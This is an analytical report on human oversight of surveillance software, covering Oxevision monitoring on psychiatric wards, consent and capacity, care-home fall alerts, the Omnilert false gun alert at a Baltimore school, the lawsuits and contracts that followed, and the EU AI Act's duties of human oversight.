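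Other cases were similar. Elise Sebastian died in 2021, aged 16. Her family's lawyer says staff muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. Michael Nolan died at Basildon hospital two days before Hart. An inquest heard that staff there had used Oxevision in place of physical observations, and the jury found their training inadequate. In March 2023 a patient died in a London hospital where staff had relied on the system while it was switched off. Democracy for Sale's investigation *Is it safe?* covers the Basildon and London deaths and reports that the London trust dismissed three people.

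The death of Nicholas Markham in April 2024 shows why it matters that the system has no alarm for breathing. *A long wait for answers*, an account of the inquest by the law firm Ison Harrison, reports that staff did not physically check him for many hours overnight and that their last entry recorded him as asleep when he had already died. The coroner found that some staff had misunderstood what the system was for and taken too much reassurance from it. The case is strong evidence of poor checking, but the coroner concluded that earlier intervention would not have saved Markham, who had an undiagnosed heart condition.

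#### Why staff might reset a correct alert

An alert set to go off after three minutes in the bathroom would go off during most showers. If each of a ward's 12 patients spent more than three minutes in the bathroom five times a day, staff would get 60 alerts a day, or 1,800 in a 30-day month. If one of those concerned an emergency, a nurse who reset every alert from the office would miss it but be right the other 1,799 times.

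This makes the lapse predictable, and a manager could have calculated it before installing the system. It doesn't excuse her, since the rule required a check each time. Raising the threshold to ten minutes would spare staff many trips to patients in the shower, but it would also leave a patient in danger alone for seven minutes longer.

North Staffordshire's managers did consider the risk that staff would rely too much on the technology and miss other processes. In a November 2020 business case, which the trust released in response to a *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025), they rated its likelihood as 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The planned remedies were mostly training, written guidance and reminders that the system did not replace existing policies. These may not be enough, because Green's review of human oversight found that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions.

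LIO's founder, Lionel Tarassenko, told Democracy for Sale that there was no evidence that "the appropriate use" of Oxevision had contributed to any inpatient's death. This may be true, but it covers only appropriate use, which leaves out most of the cases above. Hospitals have to decide whether the system is suitable for the staff they have, including temporary workers on a busy night. A product that is safe only when people follow the procedure can make a ward more dangerous.

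The deaths don't show that it did so overall. The inquiry heard that five patients whom Oxevision was monitoring at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Interpreting that number requires knowing how many patients the system monitored and how many died on similar wards without it. Cozens told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents that could have caused serious harm, but staff might have noticed many of those anyway.

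### What the studies show

The 2020 business case drew on a one-year study that mainly compared incidents before and after installation on four acute wards and one intensive care ward. On the acute wards, self-harm in bedrooms fell by 22% and assaults in bedrooms fell by 15%. On the intensive care ward, assaults in bedrooms fell by 26%. Another study reported 40% fewer uses of rapid sedation related to assaults. Neither study had been published yet, and many of the documents the trust cited were on the company's website.

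Comparisons of this kind are weak because the number of incidents on a ward depends so much on which patients are there. In 2019, before any of North Staffordshire's wards had the cameras, its three acute wards recorded 170, 10 and 222 incidents of self-harm. If one patient who self-harmed every few days went home, a ward's total could fall by more than 22% even if staff worked exactly as before.

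The business case also cited an evaluation of night checks on a ward called Vaughan Thomas, where staff made more than 17,000 observations over 755 patient nights. It described the digitally assisted checks as being as safe as conventional ones. All the patients surveyed reported better sleep, and 86% reported more privacy and dignity. These are real benefits, since a nurse opening the door every hour with a torch can make it very hard to recover. But 755 patient nights are too few to establish equal safety. Unexpected or unintended events cause about one death per 2,700 patient days in mental health hospitals, according to *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022). At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 deaths during the evaluation, so a doubling of the risk could easily go unnoticed.

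North Staffordshire had planned to install Oxevision on seven wards, but its pilot began in 2024 with only two, an older people's ward and a six-bed intensive care unit. After six months, staff were very positive about physical health monitoring, patients' sleep and less restrictive observations. Patients and carers were positive too, but the trust acknowledged that it had little data from them. A later paper reviewed the pilot against national principles, including one that trusts should measure a technology's effect on patients. It included staff opinions and counts of consent, but no figures for falls, assaults, alerts or false alarms.

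#### Who paid for and wrote the research

The same paper said there was a "significant body" of peer-reviewed literature showing Oxevision's benefits, including three economic evaluations. But in November 2024 an independent review found "insufficient evidence" that surveillance technologies on mental health wards were improving safety or reducing costs. NHS England, which oversees the health service, had commissioned the review through a national research institute. The review covered nine studies of Oxevision, among other research. Democracy for Sale reports that only one of the nine was both rated high-quality and free of declared conflicts of interest. The other eight declared conflicts connected to Oxehealth, and some had the company's employees as co-authors.

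Tarassenko replied that independent clinicians wrote the papers and kept editorial control, and that the company's staff were listed as co-authors because they had contributed. Almost every study has a link to the company, so the results have had little independent checking, although a conflict of interest doesn't make them wrong.

Two statisticians instructed by the public inquiry in Essex reviewed the evidence again in July 2026. According to Edwards in *Mental health services in Essex*, a newsletter on the hearings, they found "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision and similar systems. They accepted that the technology was feasible and might have operational uses, but saw no strong, independent evidence that it made patients safer or was cost-effective. They called for independent randomised trials. A trial could assign some wards to use the cameras and others to go without,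 and record deaths, injuries and falls the same way in both groups.

The statisticians did think the system could probably save money by reducing the hours staff spend watching a single patient. The business case cites a 24-bed dementia facility in Coventry and Warwickshire that cut one-to-one observations by 71% and released 8,260 staff hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is nearly the same as having one fewer person watching patients around the clock. Patients may be better off if staff spend those hours talking with them. But if the hospital cuts the hours to save money, it is using the cameras in the way that CQC tells its inspectors to look out for. An economic evaluation that counts the saved hours as a benefit also needs good evidence that the missing observations did no harm, and the research so far doesn't provide it.

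### From blanket use to individual consent

The public argument over consent began with a trial on a 12-bed women's ward in Camden and Islington, north London. Some patients objected to cameras in their bedrooms, one made a formal complaint, and the Guardian covered the dispute in December 2021. The trust suspended its use of the system and admitted that the patients' concerns were valid. It said the pandemic had left too few stable staff to explain the cameras consistently, and that people within the trust had disagreed about whether patients could opt out. It also accepted that it had paid too little attention to privacy in what it called the patients' only private space.

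The case prompted England's mental health nurse directors to commission the guidance by Odunlade and colleagues, published in September 2022. The working group included six directors of nursing, a patient representative, a carer representative and Oxehealth's UK managing director, who left the room for some sensitive discussions. It offered hospitals two models without recommending either:

- Under implicit consent, the system is on for everyone from admission. A patient can object at any time, and the senior clinician responsible for their care decides whether to turn it off.
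- Under explicit consent, the system stays off until the patient agrees, and a patient who is able to decide can withdraw at any time.

Most hospitals with the cameras were then using some form of implicit consent, a term that overstates how far patients have agreed. Silence counts as agreement, though a patient may say nothing because she is too ill or too frightened to ask. If she refuses, her refusal is treated only as a request for a doctor to consider.

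The guidance gave serious reasons for covering everyone, though. Patients who can't predict a suicidal impulse, or won't mention it, might benefit most. Switching the system off in individual rooms is also risky, because after a patient who refused goes home, staff may forget to turn it back on for the next one and wait for alerts that cannot come. The London death in 2023, in which staff relied on a system that was off, shows that this fear is realistic. But a trust can reduce the risk without filming people who refuse. RDaSH, for example, requires staff to check that the system is working at each admission where they have authority to use it.

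NHS England's principles, published in early 2025, put consent first. A hospital needs the patient's consent, the consent of someone who can lawfully act for them, or a best-interests decision. CQC's guide, published that August, tells inspectors to look for an individual care plan or risk assessment covering the technology. It rules out covert surveillance and calls for clear signs naming the person in charge. It also says hospitals should not use the technology like security cameras, except in unusual circumstances such as corroborating an allegation of abuse by staff.

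#### How three trusts applied the change

North Staffordshire's documents give conflicting accounts of consent and of what staff can see. The paper reviewing its pilot says staff ask each patient on admission and turn the system off if the answer is no. The operating procedure that North Staffordshire released as current in October 2025 says that individual consent "will not be required", and that staff will follow an objection "if clinically safe to do so". The procedure also says that privacy and dignity will never be affected because staff can't see live data, but just before that it says they see a clear live view for 15 seconds. A nurse who used this document to answer a patient's questions could unintentionally mislead him.

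The Essex trust changed its practice later and under more pressure. In October 2025, one of its directors told the public inquiry that staff now actively sought consent, and admitted that misuse of the system was possible, according to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. In March 2026, England's health service ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a patient known as Miss B for failings in how it used Oxevision in her treatment. The trust considered pausing the system altogether, but decided instead to keep each camera off until the patient gives informed consent, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

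RDaSH has the clearest rule of the three. If a patient who is able to decide refuses, staff must not use the system, even if they consider it clinically appropriate, and must find another way to keep the patient safe. Senior clinicians review each decision within 24 hours and then weekly. If a patient withdraws consent, monitoring stops, but the trust may keep earlier data as part of the health record.

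#### Why campaigners want more than consent

Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people with experience of psychiatric wards, wants the cameras out of bedrooms. In December 2025, its barrister asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust stop using them there within three months, on wards for adults, older people and children. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) calls for the whole health service to stop using the system immediately.

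The camera itself harms some patients. A former patient called Sophina told Democracy for Sale that it was "the first thing you see when you open your eyes". She said she became constantly watchful and too scared to sleep properly. Sophie Alderman, 27, who died at an Essex hospital in August 2022, had complained about the camera in her room and believed the government had hacked into it. Her mother told the inquiry that the monitoring contributed to her daughter's paranoia. The same sensor can help some patients sleep and keep others awake, which is a strong argument against using it on everyone by default. Cozens accepted at the inquiry that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone".

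Asking each patient may not fully solve the problem either. A detained patient depends on the same staff for leave and for a favourable report at her next review, so she may agree to avoid seeming difficult. This pressure is a reason to involve an independent advocate, as RDaSH's policy allows, and to offer the choice again when the patient is calmer. It is a weaker reason to deny the system to a patient who wants it so that he isn't woken every hour.

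At a hearing on 20 October 2026, the inquiry considered whether to make recommendations before its final report. A barrister for more than 70 bereaved families asked it to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. The chair, Kate Lampard, had said earlier that she wanted more evidence but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought it necessary.

### When the patient cannot decide

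Consent protects only people who can give or refuse it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires staff to assume that an adult can make a decision unless it is established that they can't. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it up or communicating a choice. Someone may be able to decide what to eat but not whether to accept a camera, and their ability to decide about the camera may change from day to day. Neither making a choice that staff consider unwise nor being detained proves that a patient lacks capacity.

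If the patient lacks capacity, staff may be able to make a best-interests decision. They must consider the patient's wishes, feelings and values, consult people close to the patient where practical, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. A relative can consent on the patient's behalf only if they have legal authority over such decisions, for example under a power of attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise, the relative can tell staff what the patient would have wanted, but staff remain responsible for the decision.

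This matters because many patients on some wards lack capacity. North Staffordshire counted admissions to its two pilot wards between November 2024 and February 2025.

| | Intensive care unit | Older people's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 39 | 27 |
| Consented | 22 | 2 |
| Refused | 1 | 0 |
| Lacked capacity to consent | 16 | 24 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 |

On the older people's ward, which cares for people with dementia, nearly nine in ten patients could not consent, so their protection depended on the quality of best-interests decisions. The trust found evidence that staff were discussing these decisions, but the details were scattered through clinical notes and hard to retrieve. It could easily count how many patients lacked capacity, but not how often staff had considered alternatives or decided against using the camera.

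On the intensive care unit, 22 of the 23 patients who could decide agreed to the system's use. This suggests the system can work even when patients are asked first, despite the fears of some supporters of blanket use. The high rate of agreement may also reflect how staff put the question, since people in hospital often agree to what looks like standard care.

A good best-interests decision involves comparing the camera with what would happen without it. A 15-second camera view may be the less restrictive choice for a man with dementia who becomes frightened when strangers enter his room at night. A quiet visit from a nurse she knows is probably better for a woman who believes that someone is spying on her. RDaSH requires the decision to authorise only the least restrictive use that meets the patient's needs, so staff might allow alerts about getting out of bed but not routine night checks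 by video.

### Falls and night checks among older people

Care homes use similar technology mostly to prevent or detect falls. Some software, like the Alberta system, raises an alert after a resident has fallen, which can shorten the time the resident spends on the floor. Other software raises an alert when a resident starts to leave the bed, so that a carer may arrive before the resident falls. That works only if the carer is close by, because an unsteady person can fall within seconds of standing up.

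North Staffordshire's business case cites a two-year study in a 24-bed hospital for older adults, in which bedroom falls dropped by 48% after staff began using Oxevision. Harmful falls dropped by 82% and visits to emergency departments by 68%. These effects, if real, would be valuable, since a broken hip can end an older person's independence. But the study compared the hospital with its own past, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Falls can also vary widely between wards without the system. In 2019, one of North Staffordshire's wards for older people recorded 85 falls and another recorded 48, which is 44% fewer.

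The results may also not transfer to a care home, where far fewer staff are on duty at night. Suppose a home has 40 residents who each get out of bed twice a night, usually to go to the toilet. If every exit triggered an alert, staff would get 80 a night. If each alert took three minutes to answer, two carers on ten-hour shifts would spend a total of four hours answering them, or a fifth of their combined time. If the home had two night-time falls a week, only about one alert in 280 would come before a fall.

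Most of these alerts would be false alarms, even though someone really had left the bed. The home could limit alerts to the eight residents most likely to fall, reducing them to 16 a night and the work to less than 50 minutes. But a fall by any of the other 32 residents might then go unnoticed until the next check.

Acoustic monitoring is meant to reduce the number of checks. A microphone in each bedroom picks up sounds such as shouting, coughing or a thud, and software alerts a carer if a sound is loud or unusual enough. The carer may be able to listen before deciding whether to go in. In the same home, checking every resident every two hours would mean opening 200 bedroom doors over a ten-hour night. If the microphones produced 60 alerts, and the carer could dismiss 40 of them by listening, she would make 20 visits instead. Residents would sleep better, and she would have time to sit with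 someone who was awake and upset.

The risk is that she will miss problems she might have found on the 180 visits she no longer makes. A resident who slides to the floor, lies in a wet bed or stops breathing may make no sound that the software recognises. Deaf residents who can't judge how loudly they are calling, and people too weak to call, may also get less help than those who shout. Microphones raise the same question of consent as cameras, since they may pick up a prayer or a private conversation with a visitor. Before ending its regular rounds, a home could continue them alongside the microphones for a few weeks and record every problem that a carer finds in a silent room.

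## Who is responsible when the human check fails?

At Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, software mistook 16-year-old Taki Allen's crisp packet for a gun. Reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. People had already caught the software's mistake, so that mistake alone doesn't explain what happened to him.

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the evening of the incident, 20 October 2025.

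| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

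The principal made her report 11 minutes after the cancellation. School officials said she did not know that the security office had cleared the incident, according to The Baltimore Banner.

Allen and three friends were outside the school, eating crisps after football practice. *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts what happened next, according to the students' later lawsuit. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon. One said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

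### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Under the district's procedure, trained staff in its central safety office validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The procedure gave the Kenwood principal no part in the decision, but she could still telephone a police officer after staff had cancelled an alert.

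The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. A screenshot does not update, so it still shows a suspected gun after reviewers have decided there isn't one.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the design of the alerts could contribute to this mistake. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone doing that on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. She told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who said they had cleared the school grounds. Her attempt to reach safety staff counts in her favour because the district expects administrators to do so. It is unclear when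 she tried or why she didn't get through.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five of them in the school system and ten in the police department. Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone will miss a real gun, but more likely that someone will act on a false alarm. If each of 15 recipients overlooked a cancellation and called the police once in 10,000 cancelled alerts, the district could expect four or five needless police responses over 3,000 such alerts. The district has sent its staff thousands of alerts since 2023, so a procedure that depended on every recipient noticing every cancellation was likely to fail eventually.

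Baltimore County also pays $560,000 a year for an earlier human check, in which Omnilert's own monitoring staff review alerts that pass a threshold before forwarding them, according to Matthews (2026) in the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert's staff forwarded this false alarm. The district's reviewers caught it, but the principal passed it on without knowing that the reviewers had caught it.

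The inspector general reported how often the district's reviewers had to do this. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it then forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts for the district, and fewer than four would require notifying the police. As with Gaggle's 3%, the figures do not show whether any discarded item was a real gun.

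The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general did, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The distinction matters when judging how accurately the software detects weapons, but much less to a principal deciding whether to call the police, since calling about every forwarded alert would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

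According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that it had detected a gun. Unless high-scoring alerts were far more reliable than the rest, that number was badly misleading. A principal who believed it would have thought a gun almost certain, when the system's record suggested that one was very unlikely.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general had received complaints that the system was ineffective and that it targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The report, released in November 2025, found that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and movement, not race or gender. Allen was holding something near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers, and the position and angle of his hand set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson attributed the alert more to how the light fell on the packet.

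This is less reassuring than it sounds, because software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if it handles some combinations of skin tone and lighting badly. To test for that, investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates between groups of students, and no such comparison appears in the press accounts of the report. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, a question that examining the software cannot answer.

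Investigators couldn't verify a claim that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training, though an online course was available to staff. It is hard to blame a principal for not following a procedure if the district can't show that it taught her the procedure.

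The inspector general was also concerned about who had authority over an alert. The district's safety office could cancel an alert, but the district's procedures still allowed a cancelled alert to reach the police as a possible live threat. Once the police are involved, the district loses control of the alert, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, a local television report. The reviewers could therefore cancel an alert in the software but had no reliable way to stop people acting on it.

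The report recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations, which it said affirmed its own internal review. It said it had already retrained all administrators that November.

These changes should make a repeat less likely, but they mostly rely on people being more careful. A principal could still phone an officer about an alert that reviewers had cancelled a minute earlier. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes stricter rules in *Omnilert*, its page about the case. Police dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

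That rule would have prevented the armed response at Kenwood, but it could also delay the police when reviewers are wrong. If reviewers cancelled an alert about a real gun and a teacher in the corridor then saw the gun, she shouldn't have to persuade the central office before the police would come. A district could treat what a witness sees in person as a new emergency and send any report based only on the original image back to the reviewers.

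### The students' lawsuit

The four students, all Black, sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. Their case, *Allen v. Omnilert*, names the company, the county, the board of education and individual school and police officials. Simpson reports that the principal is among them.

The complaint alleges that the police stopped and searched the students unlawfully, that school officials failed to set up adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent in providing its service. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026), the press release announcing the case, blames "a chain of human failures" set off by the software's error. It also alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts.

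None of this has been tested in court, and one allegation seems too broad. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district had a protocol, and its reviewers followed it correctly in two minutes. The students have a stronger argument that the protocol did not require the people who could call the police to honor a cancellation.

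The plaintiffs want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's software, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. To grant that order, a judge would have to decide what adequate human oversight of a gun detector involves, and that decision could matter more to other districts than the damages.

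Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it to people for review. The district and the police have defended the initial review but accepted that the handling of the cancelled alert went wrong. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the use of the software within days of the incident.

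The case will test whether the maker of a gun detector can be liable for a false alarm (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). Causation may be the hardest point. In a negligence case, a defendant can argue that someone else's later act broke the link between its mistake and the harm. Omnilert can point out that the district had cancelled the alert, and that the police came because of a phone call the company didn't make. The students can reply that a company should expect a frightened staff member to act on an alarming image, particularly if the company's messages make the correction easy to miss.

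Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite mistake. In May 2026, a student injured in the Antioch High School shooting in Nashville sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system at the school. The student alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the gun, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit what it can detect. Omnilert has said that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software.

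The lawsuits press the company to reduce both false alarms and missed incidents, but moving the alert threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. No detector can avoid every error, so it would be unreasonable for a court to hold the company liable for all of them. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the company was honest about both error rates and whether it designed its alerts so that people could correct them.

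### Dividing the responsibility

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said in The Baltimore Banner, "When something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points." That is true, but saying so can become a way to avoid blaming anyone. It is fairer to ask what each party could have changed and what it knew at the time.

Omnilert, which made the system, controlled the software, the score on the alert and the work of its own reviewers. It also designed the messages that carried the district's cancellation to the principal. Omnilert said the system "functioned as intended." Branch (2025), a former teacher, replied sharply in the opinion article *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* that if pointing guns at a child with a snack counts as success, the systems need questioning. Omnilert's narrower point is fair, since software that sends doubtful images to people will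 inevitably send some harmless ones. But when Omnilert announced the Baltimore County deal on its website, it promised software that could "identify gun threats, verify detections" and notify police in seconds. Having advertised verification, it can't easily leave all the responsibility for it to its customer.

The school district, as the deployer, probably bears the most responsibility for the failure of the cancellation. It decided who received alerts and what principals learned about them, and it could have changed both without changing the software. It also had two years of experience showing that hardly any alerts needed the police. A district with that record should expect someone to act on a false alarm eventually, and should plan for it.

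The district's reviewers did their job, and the criticism belongs with whoever wrote the procedure, which treated their work as finished once they had cancelled the alert. One could argue that the reviewers should have phoned the principal anyway, but calling every recipient after thousands of false alarms would hardly be practical.

Several people then acted as responders. The school's police officer could have asked the safety office about the alert before calling the precinct. Ten people in his department had received the alert, and a department official had helped cancel it, so the information was available within the police force. The officers who arrived had less information, but they controlled how they approached four teenagers and how quickly they used handcuffs.

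American law may recognise that the students were wronged without holding the officers responsible. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a stop based on another department's bulletin is unconstitutional if the department that issued it had no reasonable suspicion. It added that the officers who relied on the bulletin may still have a good-faith defence if the person they stopped sues them. A court might reason similarly about an alert that the police department had helped to cancel. Or it might find that a report from an identifiable school principal, with a picture attached, was enough to justify the stop.

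Regulators had the smallest part in these events, mainly because they had little power beforehand. No federal agency approves gun-detection software before a school buys it, and the inspector general became involved only after the complaints. Laws requiring human oversight vary by country and often don't cover this kind of system.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions often blame only the person who was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this pattern in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. She was concerned with cases in which the operator had limited control over the system's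 behaviour.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A light on their control panel seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. The operators made serious mistakes, but the panel's design made those mistakes easier to make.

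A later case shows how the law can produce the same result. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually needed no help, and people do that kind of work badly over long periods.

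The Kenwood principal fits Elish's description in some ways. The district sent her alarming images that it didn't need her to judge, in a format that could hide the correction. It also could not show that it had trained her properly. In an update eight days after the incident, the district promised steps to ensure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", which implied that the protocols were sound and the staff were the problem.

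She also had more control than an operator whose machine fails without warning. She, not the software, contacted an officer at 7:17. If she had waited until she reached the safety office, the four boys would probably have gone home that evening. She bears some of the responsibility, but not all of it. The lawsuit avoids blaming her alone by naming the company, the county and the school board as defendants alongside individuals.

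Green objects that human oversight lets a junior employee take the blame for a flawed system, which is a version of the same worry. If the person named as overseer will end up as the scapegoat, it may seem better to name no one.

But leaving the role unfilled also harms people. After Morgan-Rose Hart died on a psychiatric ward in Essex, the hospital trust could not establish who had reset the alert from her bathroom, because staff shared security passes. This left her family without an answer and didn't usefully shift the blame to the managers or the vendor. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and each can truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it.

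So the better reply to Elish's warning is to name a person and give that person real authority. At Kenwood, someone should have been in charge of the alert until everyone who had received it, including the police, had acknowledged the cancellation. The executive director of school safety, who helped cancel the alert, might have been a natural choice. Holding that person to account would be fair only if they could stop a response already under way and had enough time and staff to do so.

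Being accountable doesn't have to mean being punished. A principal who expects to lose her job over a mistake has good reason to hide the next near miss, such as a cancellation she noticed just before dialling, and the district would then lose the information it most needs. She can be required to explain fully what she did while her employer, which designed the procedure and can insure itself, pays for the harm.

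### The order against Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In November 2024, it used this power against Evolv, which sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools. Evolv had advertised that its scanners used AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items, and the FTC alleged that these claims were deceptive. In one case in October 2022, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student.

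Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from making unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons or ignore harmless items. It also had to let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Without that option, a school that discovers its scanners stop pupils over laptops and water bottles may be tied to its contract for years.

The settlement imposed no fine and did not compensate any pupil. It also did not set a minimum accuracy for scanners or require anyone to check an alert before searching a child. The FTC's theory concerns what the company told its customers, so a vendor with a very high false-alarm rate might satisfy it by disclosing that rate.

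The order's cancellation right doesn't cover Baltimore City's school system, near Kenwood, because its contract with Evolv is too recent. The school system signed the $5.5 million deal at some point in the two years before October 2025, according to Parker and Pryce in the Baltimore Sun. After the Kenwood incident, Mark Conway, a city councilman, said he was "keen to establish better safeguards" and proposed a review of the technology.

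Regulators could take the same approach to claims about human oversight. A company that advertises expert review of every alert is making a factual claim, and a regulator could check it against the number of reviewers the company employs and how many seconds they spend on each image. The order binds only Evolv, but it gives other vendors a reason to keep evidence for what they advertise.

### Suing the school

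Students can also sue the school that monitors them, and by late 2026 these lawsuits had produced some money and a few preliminary rulings. In the Lawrence case, the students have won legal fees over delayed public records, but their claims about the monitoring itself have not yet gone to trial. A court has been willing to hear claims from families in Tennessee whose children were punished or arrested over remarks. The Marana student's case is still before an Arizona state court.

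None of those cases has yet produced a final judgment on how carefully a school must check an alert, but they have been more useful for getting information. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could force a district or vendor to disclose unpublished error rates and internal warnings. In the Kenwood case, such documents might show whether other cancelled alerts had nearly led to a police response.

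Lawsuits are a poor way to find most failures, though. The Kenwood students had police body-camera footage, a public investigation, and help from a national civil rights organisation and a large law firm working for free. If a nurse dismisses a real alert about a patient, the patient may never learn that the alert existed. A student questioned needlessly by a counsellor over a short story suffers a smaller harm, and few lawyers would take the case. If courts were the only route to accountability, schools and hospitals would have much more reason to worry about dramatic mistakes than about frequent ones.

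A settlement could also limit what others learn if the parties keep its terms and the evidence confidential. The order the Kenwood students are seeking would be harder to keep private because the district would have to change its procedures before using the software again.

### What the contract can shift

The vendor and the deployer often agree in advance on who pays if the human check fails. Three kinds of clause are common in software contracts. A disclaimer states that the product won't detect every threat and that the customer is responsible for its own response. A cap limits what the vendor can owe, often to the fees paid over a year. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's losses if a third party sues.

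Suppose Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert capped the company's liability at one year's fees. Omnilert would owe the district at most about $870,000, however much the district lost. If the contract also required the district to indemnify Omnilert, the district might have to pay the company's legal costs and damages as well as its own.

Such clauses bind only the parties who signed them. The Kenwood students did not agree to any cap, so they can still ask a court to hold Omnilert responsible, and the contract has not kept the company or the district out of the lawsuit. It may still determine who pays in the end, and the public may not find out.

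Contracts can also shift more responsibility to the vendor. A district can require the vendor to report how many alerts its reviewers discard and how many turn out to be wrong, and refuse to indemnify it for faults in its own software or review. The district can also insist on the right to leave if the product doesn't perform as advertised. Evolv's customers got that right only after a federal agency intervened. Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, so the district will soon have a chance to ask for these terms, and the Kenwood case is its best argument for them.

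## What do child-safety, data and AI laws require of the person in charge?

Many of these laws require a person to be in charge of the software, but none sets a minimum for how many of its mistakes that person must catch. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't apply until December 2027 and probably exclude most of the software that watches children for signs of danger.

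### The EU's duty of human oversight

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the vendor, which must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
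- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Suppose a university's cheating-detection software flags a student who keeps looking away from the screen during an online exam. If the software often flags people who look away to think, the vendor would have to make that clear. The invigilator would also need a way to see what set off the alert, dismiss it and turn the software off.

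The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the problem, and Green found that training doesn't solve it.

Under Article 26, the deployer, in this case the university, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them (quoted in Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). An invigilator who needed her manager's permission to dismiss an alert would not have that authority. The university must also monitor how the system works, stop using it if it seems to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

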